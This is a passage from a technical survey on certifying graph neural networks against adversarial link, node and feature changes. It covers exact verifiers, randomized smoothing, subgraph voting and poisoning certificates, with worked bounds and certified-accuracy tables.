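| Hojny and colleagues, nodes | 2 layers, 32 units | Cora and CiteSeer, up to 3,312 nodes | Up to 10 deletions, 5 per node | 30 minutes; all solved almost at once |
| Hojny and colleagues, whole graphs | 3 layers, 16 units | MUTAG and ENZYMES, 18 and 33 nodes on average | Additions and deletions, 1% to 10% of the edges | 2 hours |
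| GNNev | 3 layers | Cora, CiteSeer, two fraud graphs, MUTAG, ENZYMES | Deletions, or additions from a sampled list | 5 minutes |
| RobLight | Various depths | Node graphs of 183 to 3,312 nodes, MUTAG, ENZYMES | Additions and deletions | 5 minutes per node, 10 per graph |

The difficulty of verification depends less on the size of the whole graph than on the target's neighbourhood and the number of edges the attacker may change. If the attacker can only delete links, the verifier needs just the nodes within a few steps of the target. If the attacker can add any link, every node in the graph may become a neighbour, and Hojny and colleagues judged this case too large to optimise over for node classification. GNNev allows additions only from a short list for each node, so its proofs don't cover links outside the list. Lu and colleagues write that verification has so far been limited to very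 small GNNs, such as those with three layers.

The verifiers are also too slow to run inside a training loop, where each weight update would need a new proof for every labelled node. They suit a final check on a small model, and a failed proof can be as useful as a successful one. On a graph of Amazon reviewers, GNNev tested a fraud detector that averages over neighbours, letting the attacker change only the length of a username, between 1 and 10. For 29.1% of the nodes, it found a length that changed the prediction.

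## Proving robustness by random noise or by voting, and what a proof leaves out

An exact verifier has to track each change through every layer, which limits it to small networks. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph, takes the majority answer, and uses the vote count alone to prove how much an attacker can change the graph without changing that answer. It works for any GNN because it doesn't depend on the network's internals, but the proof applies only to the majority vote, not to the underlying GNN.

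### A majority vote over noisy copies

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, were the first to apply smoothing to GNNs. Let $f$ be a trained GNN, the base model, and let $\phi(G)$ be a random copy of the graph in which each existing link disappears with probability $p_-$ and each missing link appears with probability $p_+$. The smoothed model gives node $t$ the label

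$$g(G)_t=\arg\max_y\ \Pr\big(f(\phi(G))_t=y\big).$$

The two rates are separate because real graphs have far more missing links than existing ones. Gosch and colleagues use $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$ to certify their models, and with these rates the bound is short enough to calculate by hand.

Suppose the attacker adds one link between nodes $u$ and $v$. The noise treats every other pair of nodes the same way before and after the attack, so only this pair matters. The two nodes are unlinked in 99% of the noisy copies of the clean graph, but in only 60% of the noisy copies of the attacked graph, where the noise has to remove the added link.

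Let $p$ be the share of clean copies on which the base model gives the majority label. The proof does not know which copies these are, so it assumes the worst case, in which they are all copies where the pair is unlinked. The attack makes such copies rarer by a factor of $0.6/0.99$, so the label's share under attack is at least

$$\frac{0.6}{0.99}\,p\approx0.606\,p.$$

This exceeds one half if $p$ is above 0.825, and then no choice of $u$ and $v$ can change the majority.

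With three added links, the copies fall into four groups, according to how many of the three pairs are linked.

| Linked pairs | Share of clean copies | Share of attacked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9703 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.0294 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.064 |

In the worst case, the base model gives the majority label in the groups one after another, starting with the first. If it gives that label only in the first group, the label gets 97% of the votes on the clean graph but may keep just 21.6% under attack. Reaching half the votes under attack requires another 0.284, which is 0.284/0.432, or about 66%, of the second group. That part of the second group is another 0.0193 of the clean copies, so $p$ must exceed $0.9703+0.0193\approx0.99$.

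The number of groups is always one more than the number of changed links, whatever the size of the graph. In the method that Bojchevski and colleagues generalised, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

Robustness to deleted links is easier to certify than robustness to added ones, because the noise deletes 60% of the links and the base model has to handle that even on the clean graph. Certifying robustness to five deletions requires a vote share of 0.96, less than the 0.986 required for two additions.

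There are too many possible copies to run the base model on all of them, so $p$ has to be estimated from a sample. Gosch and colleagues draw 100,000 copies and compute the lowest $p$ consistent with the vote count at a 5% significance level. If the true share is too low to justify a certificate, the chance of issuing one anyway is at most 5%. When 99.2% of the sampled copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.986 with 1,000 copies, which is too low to certify the node against three added links, and about 0.9915 with 100,000 copies, which is high enough.

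Each copy gives one vote for every node at once, which reduces the computation needed for sampling. Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML with a GCN in less than 25 minutes, using a million copies and a 1% significance level.

### What the noise does to a graph

An addition rate of 0.01 adds many random links because a graph has so many missing ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that on Cora-ML it gives each paper about 28 random links, while the average paper has six genuine ones. The deletions leave between two and three of those. The researchers write that such noise destroys the graph's structure and makes the smoothed classifier useless.

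They used a deletion rate of 0.6 and an addition rate of 0.01 for the words in the papers' features. The noise did little harm to clean accuracy, which differed by at most 2% across the rates they tried. The average paper could provably withstand about ten deleted words or three added ones, compared with two of either when the noise flipped present and absent words at the same rate. In an experiment that protected links and features together, they added links at a rate of only 0.00002, or about 79 new links in all of Cora-ML.

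Such mild noise makes added links hard to certify. With a deletion rate of 0.6 and an addition rate of 0.00002, certifying one added link takes a vote share of only 0.83, but certifying two takes more than 0.99997, slightly above what 100,000 unanimous votes can establish at the 5% level. The trainer must therefore choose between noise that leaves the graph usable and noise that yields proofs against several added links. Gosch and colleagues chose the second. Under that noise, even without an attack, an ordinary GCN's accuracy drops from 72.0% to 38.3% on CiteSeer and from 82.5% to 37.6% on Cora-ML.

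### Certified accuracy after adversarial training

A smoothing certificate is valid no matter how the base model was trained, though better training can raise the vote shares. Bojchevski and colleagues trained on noisy copies and left adversarial training to future work because they thought gradient attacks were poorly suited to discrete data. Gosch and colleagues later certified their adversarially trained models.

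The next table gives certified accuracy on CiteSeer in percent, with the vote share needed to certify a prediction against each attack. The shares come from the two-class form of the bound, so a somewhat lower share can be enough when the remaining votes are divided among several classes. The last column is for a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD, and the other three models had ordinary training.

| Attack | Vote share needed | GCN | GPRGNN | Soft Median | GPRGNN, adversarial |
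|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38.3 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 71.2 |
| 1 deletion | 0.70 | 25.2 | 52.0 | 63.4 | 71.0 |
| 1 addition | 0.825 | 15.6 | 50.2 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| 3 deletions | 0.89 | 12.0 | 48.6 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| 5 deletions | 0.96 | 4.8 | 46.1 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| 7 deletions | 0.985 | 1.9 | 44.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 |
| 2 additions | 0.986 | 1.9 | 44.4 | 62.0 | 70.7 |
| 3 additions | 0.99 | 1.7 | 44.1 | 62.0 | 70.7 |
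| 4 additions | 0.9995 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 61.5 | 70.4 |

The accuracies follow the required shares closely. Seven deletions and two additions need almost the same share, and the GCN has the same certified accuracy for both.

The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses less than one point of certified accuracy between no attack and four added links. For nearly every paper that it gets right, it can give another answer on at most about five noisy copies in 10,000, even though each copy replaces most of the paper's links with random ones. A network that ignored the links would lose nothing, and this model is close to that, as its learned filter suggested. Training against LR-BCD, which leaves the model using the links more, gives 72.3% without an attack and 67.9% with four added links. Gosch and colleagues do not report the certified accuracy of an MLP, so how much the links still help is unknown.

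Comparing the certified accuracies for three added links shows how much of the robustness comes from the model and how much from its training. Adversarial training here again includes self-training.

| Model | Ordinary training | Trained with LR-BCD | Trained with PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.7 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| GAT | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| APPNP | 32.9 | 43.0 | 42.7 |
| ChebNetII | 57.3 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
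| GPRGNN | 44.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |

Replacing the GCN with a GPRGNN adds 42 percentage points before any adversarial training, and training the GPRGNN against PR-BCD adds another 27. The same training adds only ten points to the GCN, so most of the difference between the GCN without adversarial training (1.7%) and the GPRGNN with it (70.7%) comes from the choice of model. Standard errors are at most about four points, smaller than any of these gaps.

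The 27 points also overstate the effect of adversarial training, because they include the effect of self-training, which no certified result isolates. Under actual attacks on CiteSeer at a 25% budget, self-training alone accounted for about two thirds of the GPRGNN's gain. If the certified gain splits the same way, adversarial training contributes about nine points, but that is a guess. Certifying a GPRGNN trained with pseudo-labels but without adversarial training would measure the split.

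The ranking is similar on the other two graphs that Gosch and colleagues certified. For three added links on Cora-ML, certified accuracy is 8.8% for the GCN, 47.4% for the ordinary GPRGNN, 66.5% for Soft Median and 79.0% for the GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD. On Cora the figures are 12.3%, 37.7%, 64.2% and 74.8%, in the same order.

### Certificates for injected nodes

An injected node brings several links at once. Ordinary smoothing can treat it as an existing isolated node that gains links during the attack, but a few such nodes with a few links each soon exceed the number of link changes the proof covers. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses noise that deletes whole nodes as well as single links. Its perturbation set contains every graph made by adding up to $\rho$ nodes, each with any features and at most $\tau$ links.

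The proof depends on how often the noise removes every link the attacker added. If it deletes nodes with probability $p_n$ and links with probability $p_e$, this happens with probability

$$\tilde p=\Big(p_n+(1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_e\,p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Inside the outer bracket, either the noise deletes the injected node, or it has to remove each of the node's links separately, by deleting the link or the node at its other end. With $p_A$ the lower estimate of the leading label's vote share and $p_B$ the upper estimate of the runner-up's, the prediction is certified if

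$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1.$$

Since $p_A-p_B$ is at most 1, no node can get a certificate unless $\tilde p$ exceeds one half.

If an attacker injects ten nodes with five links each and both rates are 0.8, then $\tilde p\approx0.69$, and certification requires the top label to lead by 46 percentage points. With link deletion alone at the same rate, $\tilde p$ is $0.8^{50}$, about one in 70,000, so certification is impossible.

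The noise also deletes genuine links. A genuine link survives only if the noise keeps the link and both its ends, which has a probability of 0.8% at these rates. A paper with six links has none left in more than 95% of the copies, so the base model classifies it almost entirely by its own features.

Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35% against ten injected nodes with up to five links each. A variant that leaves out the votes on isolated nodes reaches 55%, and two older certificates that they adapted to injection reach 0%. The variant also assumes that the attacker at most doubles any existing node's number of links. A fraudster with one contact who opens five helper accounts and links to them would violate this assumption.

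### Splitting the graph and voting

Voting can also work without random noise. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) assigns each link to one of $T$ subgraphs using a hash function, a fixed rule whose output looks random. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features. The GNN classifies the target node in each subgraph, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

Adding or deleting a link changes one subgraph and so at most one vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so if the winner has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $c_b$, the prediction survives up to about

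$$M=\frac{c_a-c_b}{2}$$

changes. With 100 subgraphs and a vote of 90 to 10, that is 40 changes, or 39 if a tie would go to the other label. Nothing in the argument is random, so the guarantee is certain instead of 95% or 99% likely.

An injected node with many links could still change many votes. Li and Wang's second way of splitting the graph replaces each link with two directed links, one each way, and puts all the directed links leaving a node into the same subgraph. The injected node can then send messages in only one subgraph and change at most one vote, however many links it has.

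The reported certified accuracy is about 70% for node classification at a perturbation size of 200, and about 60% for classifying whole graphs at a size of 10. The perturbation size is the total number of changed links, nodes with changed features, and added or deleted nodes. The experiments also included a network of products bought together, with 2 million nodes and 51 million links.

The figure for nodes is less impressive than it looks, because for most nodes the certified model ignores the links, so changing them could never have hurt it. A vote gap cannot exceed the number of subgraphs, so withstanding 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs. A paper with six links has neighbours in at most six of them. In the other 394 or more, the GNN sees only the paper's own features and makes the same prediction each time. These identical votes decide the outcome for every node with fewer than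 200 links.

Li and Wang's proof does not cover a fraudster who rewrites their own profile, although they present the guarantee as one against arbitrary changes. The proof relies on the fact that an isolated node cannot influence other nodes, but a change to the fraudster's own profile changes the input to all 400 votes. Rewriting the profile is also the most dangerous attack on a classifier that mostly uses the node's own features.

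### Proofs that cover training

The smoothing and voting arguments extend to poisoning if each vote comes from a separately trained model. Lai and colleagues treat training and prediction as one function of the graph. They draw a noisy copy of the graph, train a new GNN on it, record its predictions and repeat. They used 1,000 copies for poisoning, compared with 100,000 for evasion, because each poisoning copy requires a full training run.

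The other approach, used in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), divides the training data into parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote. The prediction is guaranteed not to change as long as the attacker alters no more than a set number of the classifiers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses the same idea, splitting the labels or the edges.

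Splitting the labels among classifiers is a drawback when labels are scarce. A vote needs at least 20 classifiers to withstand ten altered ones. Cora-ML has 140 labelled training papers in the usual setup, so each of the 20 would get only seven, or one per topic.

A defender against poisoning also has to decide which changes the proof should cover, because the available graph may already be altered. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that if an attacker has added links, the unknown clean graph can be reached by deleting links. A certificate against deletions then shows that the prediction is the same as it would have been on the clean graph. They obtained much better certificates of this kind using noise that only deletes links.

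### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers every attack within its perturbation set, whatever search algorithm finds it, so nobody needs to design an adaptive attack to check it. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no attack that adds three links per target can push the smoothed, ordinarily trained GPRGNN below its certified accuracy of 44.1%.

The proof guarantees nothing about changes outside the set it covers. A single certificate can cover changes to both links and features if the random noise alters both. Bojchevski and colleagues did this on Cora-ML and certified slightly fewer nodes than for either kind of change alone.

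A certified prediction can still be wrong, as with the certificates for feature flips. Bojchevski and colleagues mostly plot the share of certified nodes, including those predicted wrongly, whereas the figures from Gosch and colleagues include only correct predictions.

An attack may change a node's correct label. If the original prediction was correct, a certificate then guarantees over-robustness, meaning that the model keeps a prediction that is no longer correct. This is hard to avoid with smoothing, because the usual certificate has one budget for the whole graph and allows as many changed links at a paper with one citation as at a paper with thirty.

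A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model. A company that certifies the vote but then runs the GNN once per decision to save time has no guarantee. The certificates of Bojchevski and Günnemann hold for the PageRank model itself, but for deleted links on Cora-ML, smoothing certified many more nodes than the PageRank method did under a global budget. The PageRank method also took more than 12 hours on added links for just 50 nodes.

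The table sets the three approaches against the four ways in which an attack can be new.

| What is new | Adversarial training | Certifiable robust training | Smoothing or voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search algorithm | No guarantee. Between half and three quarters of GPRGNN's gain carried over between PR-BCD and LR-BCD | Covered for every certified node | Covered for every certified node, with 95% or 99% confidence under smoothing and with certainty under voting |
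| Size of the budget | No guarantee. GPRGNN's accuracy fell gradually just beyond the training budget | Covered up to each node's certified budget, which can exceed the one used in training | Covered up to a limit set by the vote. One set of votes serves for all budgets |
| Kind of change | Uneven. FLAG helped against injected nodes on four graphs and did harm under two of three attacks on arXiv | Not covered. Training for feature flips gives no proof for links | Covered only for changes that the noise or the split includes |
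| Stage | Little evidence. FLAG fell behind an undefended GCN on heavily poisoned Reddit data | Not covered. The proofs start from a trained model | Covered if every vote comes from a model trained on its own noisy copy or its own part of the data |
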